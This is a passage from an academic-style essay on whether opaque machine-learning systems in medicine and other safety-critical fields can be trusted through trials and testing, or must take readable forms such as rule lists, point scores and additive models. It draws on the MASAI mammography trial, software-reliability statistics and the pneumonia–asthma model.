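Defenders of the accuracy-first position want more than a seller's word, and many systems now in use would not meet their requirements. They want developers to name the exact task a system is for, test it on data from several places, compare it with current care in a prospective trial (one that follows new patients) and keep auditing it afterwards.

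Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the position a philosophical basis that they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff who have good evidence that the program is reliable can trust a dose without being able to follow the calculation. The evidence comes from four places:

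- verification and validation, which here mean comparing the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an accident of how somebody built it;
- the program's history of successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma are sceptical of explanations because a second program usually has to produce them. If that program draws a heat map of the areas of a scan that supposedly mattered, the doctor needs a reason to trust the heat map, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a good objection to relying on explanations alone. But they later describe transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require transparency.

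They also accept that a reliable prediction doesn't settle what to do. If a program correctly reports that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection, two doctors who both believe it may still act differently. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". One reason for caution is that "most of the time" could mean almost anything. A dosing program that is right 99 times in 100 is reliable in this sense, but it could still poison someone every week in a large hospital.

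### People are black boxes too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may decide within seconds, largely on whether she likes the applicant, and then give respectable reasons. People are often wrong about their own motives, and nobody expects a judge to describe the brain activity behind her ruling. Zerilli and colleagues therefore criticise a committee of the British House of Lords, which in 2018 wanted to keep AI out of decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could explain them fully, even at some loss of accuracy. They argue that this could lead to worse decisions in the fields that have the most to gain.

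They do want machines to give reasons, but the kind people give each other, such as which factors counted most, rather than a description of how the machine works internally.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* with the example of the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. The aircraft had an automatic system for adjusting its angle. A faulty sensor reported the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. In everyday terms, the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation is useless to an engineer who has to prevent the next crash, because she needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign a program but not a brain, and so bear more responsibility for how the program works.

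The software on that aircraft was ordinary programming, so the crash isn't evidence against neural networks. It does show a gap in the accuracy-first position, because people can see from a record of failures that they should stop using a system and still not know what to repair.

A machine's mistakes can also spread further than a person's. A doctor with a bad habit harms her own patients, and colleagues with different habits may notice, while a program with a bad rule applies it in every hospital that has bought it. This is a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person, though the evidence could still come from tests.

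### The MASAI trial

Some of the best evidence in favour of an opaque system comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Double reading takes a lot of skilled time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the same practice in Germany, where radiologists are in short supply and read hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer.

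The MASAI trial tested Transpara, a convolutional neural network (a common design for analysing images) whose weights no doctor can read. The program sorted the scans by risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist read each low-risk or intermediate-risk scan and two read each high-risk one, with the program's findings to help them. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

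Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. They first ran an interim analysis to check that the new method wasn't missing cancers. It covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with the same rate of false positives, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This is a demanding measure because it doesn't depend on how the program or the radiologists assessed the scan. The table also uses group sizes from The ASCO Post's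 *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
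| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to show that screening with AI was not much worse than screening without it. The researchers had set the limit at 20 percent more interval cancers. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the method narrowly passed. The trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

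The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity rises with every extra cancer that screening finds, including any that would never have harmed the woman. The expert panel thinks the gain is genuine because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel also reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

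A health service could reasonably ratify this use of Transpara without anyone examining the program's weights. It would be ratifying the program together with the radiologists, because at least one of them looked at every scan. The trial doesn't show how well the program would do alone.

### What a clean record proves

The MASAI researchers could compare interval cancers because these occurred in one or two of every thousand women. Comparing rarer failures requires much larger trials.

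Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that it gets through N runs without failing is

(1 − p)^N

If p is high, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. To find the dividing line, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

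N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / N

After 300 runs without a failure, people can be 95 percent confident that the system fails less than 1 percent of the time. After 3,000 runs without a failure, that upper limit drops to 0.1 percent. The true failure rate might be far lower, or zero, but people can't tell that from these runs.

The same limit applies to drugs. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of including no deaths from it. Even if none of the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group had suffered a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to one woman in about 17,700. Doctors and regulators accept this limit because a treatment's benefit usually outweighs a small unknown risk, and because doctors can keep watching for harm after approval.

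For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of runs, and the highest failure rate consistent with T hours without a failure is about 3/T. Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini look back on work prompted by this requirement in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011). To demonstrate this rate by testing, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies day and night would reduce this to 340 years. If one copy failed once during the test, they would need about 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion.

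In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish how reliable such software is. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same view that year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Both papers concern conventional software, but the calculation uses only the record of failures, so it applies equally to a neural network.

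Airline passengers already rely on something close to a standard of one failure in a billion hours. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the risk of a fatal accident on a commercial jet in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before being in one. An aircraft has many systems that could cause a crash, so each of them has to be much safer than the aircraft as a whole.

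Cars have an easier target. Americans suffer roughly 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the death rate) to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour nonstop would take twelve and a half years. A large company with 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day at that speed could do it in three years, but it would get most of that evidence only after the cars had been carrying the public for years.

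### How far machine learning is from the target

On ImageNet, a well-known test in which programs name the object in a photograph, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent. Safety standards call for failure rates below one in a billion in some critical subsystems. The National Academies committee, which compares these figures, considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

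The comparison is a little unfair because it sets errors per photograph against failures of a working system. A car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and the car can miss her in one and still stop. But even if only one error in a million led to an accident, a system that made an error every hour would have an accident every million hours, a thousand times too often.

The two professions also measure different things. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy while safety engineers worry about the worst case. An average can hide the worst case completely. A car that always fails at a particular kind of level crossing still has an excellent average if it handles 99.99 percent of situations perfectly.

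### Other evidence of reliability

Engineers usually combine test hours with what they know about how a system works, who built it and how similar systems have behaved. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this prior evidence can add to the test results.

Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous fault. If it has one, she expects the program to fail about once in 10,000 hours. Such a faulty program would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving a 30,000-hour test, so a clean test raises her confidence from 90 to 99.4 percent. Now suppose the fault would appear only once in 10 million hours. The faulty program would almost certainly survive the same test, and her confidence would stay at 90 percent. Yet a program that fails once in 10 million hours is still a hundred times worse than the aviation target. For failures this rare, nearly all the confidence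 has to come from what the engineer knew before the test.

An assessor may know a great deal about a simple program before testing it, and may even have a mathematical proof. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing life-critical systems so that formal methods and reliability calculations remain feasible, for instance by limiting the number of interacting parts. But no one can start out 90 percent sure that a neural network is free of faults if it gets several photographs in every hundred wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability that people can validate, but not enough to reach the highest targets.

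Simulation can supply many more hours, and it is especially useful for events too rare or dangerous to stage. Suppose a certain emergency happens once in 100,000 hours of driving, and a car may have at most one resulting accident per billion hours. The car then has to handle all but one in 10,000 such emergencies. Engineers can demonstrate this with 30,000 simulated runs without an accident, instead of 3 billion hours on the road.

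This is a huge saving, but only if the engineers have thought of every dangerous kind of event, know how often each one happens, and can simulate it closely enough. The National Academies committee recommends building such a catalogue of scenarios, but warns that a system trained in simulation may do worse in reality and that systems on open roads will encounter things nobody has catalogued.

Redundancy is another way to avoid billions of hours of testing, but it depends on the programs failing independently. If two separately built programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testing each program takes 300,000 hours, which is feasible. But if one in every hundred failures of the first program comes from a situation that also makes the second fail, they will fail together once in 10 million hours,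 a thousand times as often as calculated.

Engineers can't easily show that joint failures are rare enough, because they would have to watch both programs for billions of hours. Butler and Finelli made this point against redundant software in general. They also rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, because these too require far too much testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that using separately built versions brings some gain in reliability over using one. The gain may be small for two neural networks trained on the same data, since both will probably fail on whatever the data left out.

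Measurement can still be useful for software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that people can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try. Whether testing is practical depends largely on how reliable the system must be. An emergency shutdown system that has to work 9,999 times out of 10,000 needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, which a laboratory may well be able to run.

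### When the model changes

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If a company retrains a neural network, even to correct one known error, many of its weights may change, and so may its behaviour on cases unrelated to the error. The old version's record is evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the MASAI trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara. Nearly five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final results. A hospital that buys a later version has to assume that it is at least as good as the one in the trial. That is often reasonable, and the developer can support the assumption by running both versions on the same stored scans. But this comparison can't show whether radiologists respond to the new version in the same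 way, so it replaces only part of the trial.

Freezing the system would keep its record valid, but the system couldn't adapt when cars meet new kinds of vehicle or hospitals meet new diseases. The National Academies committee therefore wants operators to detect these changes, collect data on them and retrain the system. Each retraining, however, makes the accumulated record less relevant. A self-driving fleet that changes its software every month will never drive 275 million miles on one version.

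### How a test can hide a wrong rule

The 3/N formula also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and test the system on that part. This catches a system that has merely memorised its examples, but it can't catch a false pattern that runs through all the data.

Suppose all the X-rays of sick patients in a collection came from hospital A and all the X-rays of healthy patients came from hospital B. A network can classify every image correctly by learning to recognise the hospital. It will also classify every test image correctly, since those came from the same two hospitals. With 10,000 test images, the formula gives an error rate below 0.03 percent. That figure is correct for images collected in this way, but it doesn't measure whether the network can recognise disease. Adding more test images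 from the same hospitals would make people more confident in the network, even though it had only learned to tell the hospitals apart.

Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. The National Academies committee mentions a program that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues examined networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images of infected patients came from different sources than those of uninfected patients. The networks had picked up differences between the sources, including text markers on the X-rays, and did much worse on images from other hospitals.

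A system can also fail in a new place without having learned a shortcut. Training usually favours common cases, because that is the easiest way to reduce the average error. For example, a program might get 1 percent of common cases wrong and 30 percent of rare ones. In a university hospital where the rare kind makes up 2 percent of cases, its error rate would be about 1.6 percent. In a veterans' hospital where that kind makes up 20 percent, the same program would have an error rate of 6.8 percent.

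The best-known failure outside a developer's own data involved a program that the medical-records company Epic had sold to hundreds of American hospitals. It warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but Wong and colleagues measured 63 percent. The program missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18 percent of all hospital stays.

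These results describe programs that are several years old, and the recent evidence from breast screening is much better. MASAI tested its program on women arriving for routine screening, not on images from a developer's collection. The expert panel also cites two non-randomised studies in which AI raised the detection rate by 17 and 18 percent. In the first, false positives also fell by 32 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomised trials of both. A neural network can therefore perform well outside its developer's data, but a hospital still can't assume that an untested one will.

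Wong and colleagues exposed the sepsis program's failings without looking inside it, by comparing its scores with which patients had become ill. External tests like this are probably the most useful single check on an opaque medical system. They work less well when the outcomes are misleading. For example, one model rated asthmatic patients at low risk of dying from pneumonia because hospitals had given them intensive care. Such a model can predict deaths accurately in every hospital and still be dangerous for deciding who needs treatment.

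Testers can also look for shortcuts by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a photograph, and checking whether the answer changes. This works only for shortcuts they have thought of. The National Academies committee also wants better explanation tools, so that engineers can see which parts of an image a network is using. It concludes that some assumptions behind a learned system, such as the assumption that its training data varied in all the ways that will matter, are impossible to check before deployment.

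### Where trials are enough

A trial can replace reading a system's knowledge when the outcome is common enough to count, people learn reasonably soon whether the system was right, and conditions stay much the same between the trial and the use. Mammography meets all three criteria. Sepsis warnings could too, if each hospital ran its own trial. A hospital treats many patients with sepsis and usually learns within days who had it, so it could run a warning program in the background for a few months, compare its alerts with what happened, and only then let doctors act on them. In such cases, requiring that doctors be able to read the program's knowledge would add little safety, and more patients could die if the readable alternative were less accurate.

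Nuclear reactor control fails the first condition because the accidents that matter most are too rare to count. Missile warning is an even harder case. Operators can measure how often a warning system raises a false alarm, as American forces did in 1979 and 1980, but there has never been a large missile attack to show whether the system would recognise one. A single false alarm that leaders acted on could also do more damage than any number of correct answers could offset.

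Self-driving cars are somewhere in between. Minor crashes are common enough to measure within months, but measuring deaths takes years, and roads and software change in the meantime. A low rate of minor crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of deaths, since the two may have different causes.

For systems that trials can't cover, the National Academies committee suggests surrounding the learned part with guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. Suppose a neural network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and a separate guardrail fails to stop one such error in a million. Together they would cause an accident once in a billion hours. Engineers can establish the network's error rate with a few thousand hours of testing, without reading its weights. But establishing the guardrail's failure rate by testing alone would require about 3 million realistic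 errors. Engineers would do better to make the guardrail simple enough for people to read and verify.

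## What form must learned knowledge take for a person to check it?

Engineers who want a readable guardrail, and anyone else who wants to check learned knowledge before using it, have to choose a form for that knowledge. The main choices are rule lists, decision trees, point scores, additive models and logic programs. People can read any of these when it is small. Experiments suggest that some become too hard to follow at only a handful of rules, and people who can follow a rule may still judge it badly.

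### Rules, trees and points

A rule list is a series of IF-THEN rules that a program tries in order until one applies. Seneviratne, Capuzzo and Van Woensel (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems*, use a few hand-written loan rules as an illustration. Arranged as a list, and with a made-up threshold for the credit score, they run:

> IF monthly debts are at least 35 percent of income, THEN refuse the loan. ELSE IF the credit score is below 620, THEN refuse. ELSE lend.

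Alex has debts of $2,000 a month, which is 40 percent of a $5,000 monthly income, so Alex fails the first rule and is refused the loan. Beth's debts are 30 percent of her income, but she fails the second rule with a credit score of 605. Charlie, with debts at 20 percent of income and a credit score of 700, gets the loan. A reviewer can question each threshold and work out that Alex would have passed the first rule with debts below $1,750.

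Long lists are hard to check because the word ELSE makes each rule depend on the ones before it. The second rule covers only people whose debts are under 35 percent of income, though it doesn't mention debts. The thirtieth rule in a list covers only cases that none of the first 29 caught, so nobody can judge it without reading those 29. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that compared ordered lists with unordered sets, in which every rule stands by itself. People who read the sets answered questions faster and more accurately, and they were three times as accurate when they had to describe a category in writing. But two rules in a set can apply to the same case and conflict, as the penicillin rules do.

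A decision tree for the same loans would test debts first, and test the credit score only on the branch for people with low debts. A reviewer can follow one branch without reading the others. But trees often have to repeat the same tests. Suppose a bank wants to refuse people with both high debts and an unstable income, and also people with both a low credit score and a recent default. A tree that starts with debts has to test score and default in two places, and anyone who corrects one copy has to remember to correct the other.

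Trees also grow quickly. If every branch has ten yes-or-no questions, the tree has 1,024 endings. A doctor can take one patient through ten questions in a minute or so, but she would have to consider all 1,024 endings to approve the whole tree. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, reviews an experiment with a similar result. Participants found it considerably harder to answer logical questions about a model, such as whether it supported a given statement, than to classify a new case with it. They were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models, and did best with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid.

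Point scores are the most compact of these forms. Doctors use one called CURB-65 to judge how severe a case of pneumonia is:

> A patient gets one point each for confusion, high blood urea, breathing at least 30 times a minute, low blood pressure, and being 65 or older.

On CURB-65, a five-item score for pneumonia severity, a confused 70-year-old who is breathing 32 times a minute scores 3, which counts as severe. If the score is 0 or 1, doctors usually consider treating the patient at home. A reviewer can check all five items in a few minutes and ask, for example, whether confusion should count for as much as age. Because the score is so simple, it misses some differences in age. A 64-year-old gets no point for age, and a 95-year-old gets the same single point as a 65-year-old. Longer scores are harder to check as a whole, because a reviewer can't picture the total for every combination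 of, say, twenty items.

### The pneumonia model

A generalised additive model replaces each point with a curve, so risk can rise gradually with age. The best-known example also concerns pneumonia, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes its history.

In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, a network ranked a patient who died as higher-risk than a survivor in 86 percent of pairs (an AUC of 0.86, the same measure used for the sepsis program), compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each attribute one fixed weight. The team still chose logistic regression because it judged the networks too risky to use on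 real patients.

The reason was that another program had learned, from one of the sets of records, the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in lecture slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose that 5 percent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20 percent would die without it, while 11 percent of other patients die. A program that learns from the records puts the asthmatic patients' risk at 5 percent, lower than that of the other patients. If the hospital therefore sends the asthmatic patients home, 20 percent of them die. The prediction was correct for asthmatic patients who received intensive care, but the hospital used it to decide whether they should receive that care.

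Whether the rule is valid therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The model even scores better with the rule in ordinary testing, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

Since the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks had almost certainly learned it too. The team knew several ways to correct a network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. In a network, the influence of asthma runs through many weights that also carry the influence of other attributes, so there is no single number to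 look up. Someone who suspected a problem could have changed the asthma input and watched the prediction, but the team discovered the pattern only because a different program had expressed it as a rule.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86 percent had died, and described each by 46 attributes. They trained an additive model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has the form

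ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + a few terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the probability that the patient dies, b is a baseline, and each f is a curve that turns one attribute into an addition to the risk or a subtraction from it. The terms at the end cover pairs of attributes, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view each as a coloured map. The program fits the single curves first and then looks for pairs that explain what the curves have missed. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs.

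A risk of about 10 percent corresponds to a baseline of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else about the patient matters, the total is −0.85, and

p = 1 / (1 + e^0.85) ≈ 0.30

For a patient under 50, age subtracts about 0.27. If no other attribute contributes, the total is −2.47 and the risk is about 8 percent. A doctor can do this sum for any patient and see how much each attribute contributed.

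A reader can see on the asthma graph that having asthma lowers the predicted risk. An editor can remove the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because every graph averages zero across the training patients, removing one doesn't bias the other predictions. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less safe, since the program might recover part of the pattern from a related attribute such as wheezing. If the editor redraws the graph, the records can't show how high the line should go, because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. A doctor has to supply that number from experience, as the specialist did for PUFF.

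In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma. The rules had exposed the asthma problem in the 1990s, but nobody had noticed these other patterns. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the old neural network had probably learned such patterns too, but the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease that would have revealed them. The heart-rate graph also looked odd, because staff had entered normal readings as zero, leaving no heart rates between 40 and 120 in the records.

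Caruana and colleagues compared their models with others on these records and on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

| Method | Can people read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
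| Random forest (many trees combined) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (also many trees) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The 1990s neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia records, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model. With about 470 deaths among the test patients, differences of a few thousandths may be due to chance. Still, the readable models did no worse than the tree-based ones.

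The readmission model had 4,456 terms, because the hospital had recorded nearly 4,000 attributes. If a specialist spends five minutes on each graph, she can review the pneumonia model in less than five hours, but the readmission model would take her about nine working weeks. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts can't examine so many terms carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributed to one patient's risk, since usually fewer than 100 matter for any one person. This helps a doctor treating that patient much more than it helps someone who has to approve the whole model, because a dangerous graph may not come up until a patient arrives whose risk depends on it.

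### Logic programs and Michie's three grades

The forms described so far treat each case as a list of attributes. Logic programs can also describe relations between things, which makes them useful for subjects such as chemistry, where it matters which atom is bonded to which. A learning program receives background facts together with positive and negative examples, and looks for rules that imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Given a family tree and some examples of grandparents, it might learn:

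> X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y. X is a parent of Y if X is the father of Y. X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y.

The family tree recorded only fathers and mothers, so the program invented the concept of a parent. Without it, the definition of grandparent would need four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, and great-grandparent would need eight. A reviewer can check each rule and test it on people she knows about. But the program gives the new concept a label such as p1, and the reader has to work out that it means "parent". In *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning*, Schmid also warns that such learners are brittle and cope badly with errors in the data, since even one mislabelled example can rule out the correct program.

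In 1988, Michie proposed three grades of machine learning:

- Weak learning means that a program's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- Strong learning also requires the program to state what it has learned in symbols.
- Ultra-strong learning requires it to teach what it has learned to people, who must then do better than people who studied the data alone.

Most neural networks meet only the weak criterion. Quinlan's chess tree met the strong criterion because it represented its knowledge as explicit tests, yet a chess master couldn't understand it. The ultra-strong criterion matters for ratification, but nobody demonstrated it for thirty years, largely because researchers had no agreed way to measure understanding.

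Muggleton and colleagues based their measure of comprehensibility on school reading tests. They define a program's comprehensibility to a group of people as the group's average accuracy in classifying new cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again. A program can therefore be comprehensible to engineers but not to doctors.

In their first experiment, 78 students of cognitive science answered seven questions about each of four family relations. The students did better when the programs used familiar names than when they used meaningless labels. The hardest relation was "ancestor", even though its definition takes only four rules, so the number of rules is a poor guide to how hard a program is to understand. One of the four rules uses "ancestor" to define "ancestor": X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of some Z, and Z is an ancestor of Y. Only 32 students recognised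 what the relation meant, and they averaged 5.8 correct answers out of 7, while the 39 who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.1.

The second experiment tested for ultra-strong learning. Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented branch of chemistry, and recruited 43 students who knew logic programming. They asked 22 of the students to find the rule from examples, and only one did. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 7. After reading the rules that the learning program had found from the same examples, they averaged 5.2. Some of this gain could have come from practice, since they were taking a similar test for the second time. But the 21 students in the other group, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.3.

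This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine something they could not find for themselves, but weaker evidence that they can check it. The rules in the experiment were correct, and the chemistry was fictitious, so the students had no knowledge to judge the rules against. They had to apply the rules, whereas a doctor who ratifies a rule has to decide whether it is true, which requires more than understanding it.

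### When correct explanations make people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that studying a correct learned program can also do harm. They first tried to use such a program to teach people noughts and crosses. Three trials with different groups showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, and the schoolchildren were overwhelmed. The researchers then disguised the game by rearranging the board. In the resulting Island Game, a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource.

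Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on 9 more and then faced another 15. Everyone saw the right answers during training. Half also saw explanations, in words and pictures, which the researchers had translated from the learned program. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose first results had been neither very good nor very bad. The effect depended on how many moves the player needed to win:

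| Player can win in | What the learned program tells the player | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Make the move that wins | None |
| Two moves | Make a move that gives you two threats and your opponent none | Better than studying alone |
| Three moves | A strategy of seven clauses when written out | Worse |

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a measurable concept related to Michie's human window. An explanation has to be short enough to learn and save the person some work. The one-move rule saved no work because players could see a winning move for themselves. The three-move rule was too long, and people who learned only part of it played worse than before. Ai and colleagues used the players' written descriptions to estimate the length limit, which was about two clauses for the online group and four for a group of students.

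Those limits are rough, because the researchers derived them from the same experiment they used to support the theory, and the student comparison had only nine people. People with more than a few minutes to study could probably manage longer rules, but seven clauses is still very short compared with most learned knowledge. In the online group, the explanations improved people's play, but only 2 of 37 written descriptions of a two-move win were good. Someone who can use a rule but can't state it would have trouble explaining why she approved it.

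Researchers wrote these explanations with hand-made templates, which takes too long for large programs. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the work with language models. Their program learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the number of places where the fault could be. Language models then put this strategy into plain English, and other language models graded the explanations.

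The graders preferred these explanations to the old templates. But in a trial with people, the machine-written explanations gave no advantage over studying alone, while short explanations by experts helped participants who started out stronger. Some explanations that the graders scored highly also contained a critical mistake because they ignored the circuit's structure. The explanations date from early 2025, and newer models would probably write better ones. The study is exploratory, but it gives a good reason to test whether people understand an explanation rather than accept a language model's opinion of whether they will.

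King proposes that AI scientists should model what each reader already knows and adapt their teaching to it. This fits the experiments, since the same program helped some groups and not others. Different reviewers would then see different versions of the same knowledge, and somebody would have to check that the versions agreed.

### Which rules experts accept

Experts who understand a rule don't necessarily accept it. In 2001, Michael Pazzani, Subramani Mani and William Shankle tested this in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*. They ran a rule learner on two sets of medical records, one about screening for dementia and one about the risk of intellectual disability. In some runs, they let it use each attribute only in the direction that doctors would expect. For example, it could treat forgetting the date as a sign of dementia, but it could not treat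 remembering the date as one. They then asked experts how willing they would be to use the rules in practice.

The experts were on average more willing to use the restricted rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. This suggests that many odd-looking rules are accidents of the data that a program can avoid without losing accuracy. It also shows that experts favour rules that match what they already believe, even when those rules are no more accurate.

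That preference can lead reviewers to reject true rules, as chess masters would have done with a rule for separating king and rook, and to approve false ones, as surgeons did with the theory behind radical mastectomy. Suppose a program learns 100 rules, of which 90 are true. Reviewers find 10 of the true rules and 3 of the false ones surprising, and they reject all 13. Of the 87 rules they approve, 7 are false. Their review has reduced the share of false rules only from 10 percent to 8 and has discarded 10 true rules, which may have been the most valuable because nobody knew them.

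The asthma error was easy to notice because the curve went the wrong way. If doctors also treat patients with very high fevers more aggressively, a high fever would look less dangerous in the records than it is without treatment. The curve would still rise, as doctors expect, so reviewers would have no reason to question it. A curve with the right direction but the wrong height is probably more common than one with the wrong direction.

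Experts are also good at explaining whatever they see. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the later jump may be an artefact, and propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. This is the right response to a surprising rule. The asthma rule was useful because people asked why it held and found the answer in how hospitals treated asthmatic patients. If they had simply deleted it as absurd, they would have had no reason to suspect the graph for chest pain.

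The simplest rules are not always the most convincing. Piltaver and colleagues note that people resist very simple accounts of complex matters and find a model harder to understand when it conflicts with what they know. A reviewer who calls a rule unclear may be objecting that it is unfamiliar.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

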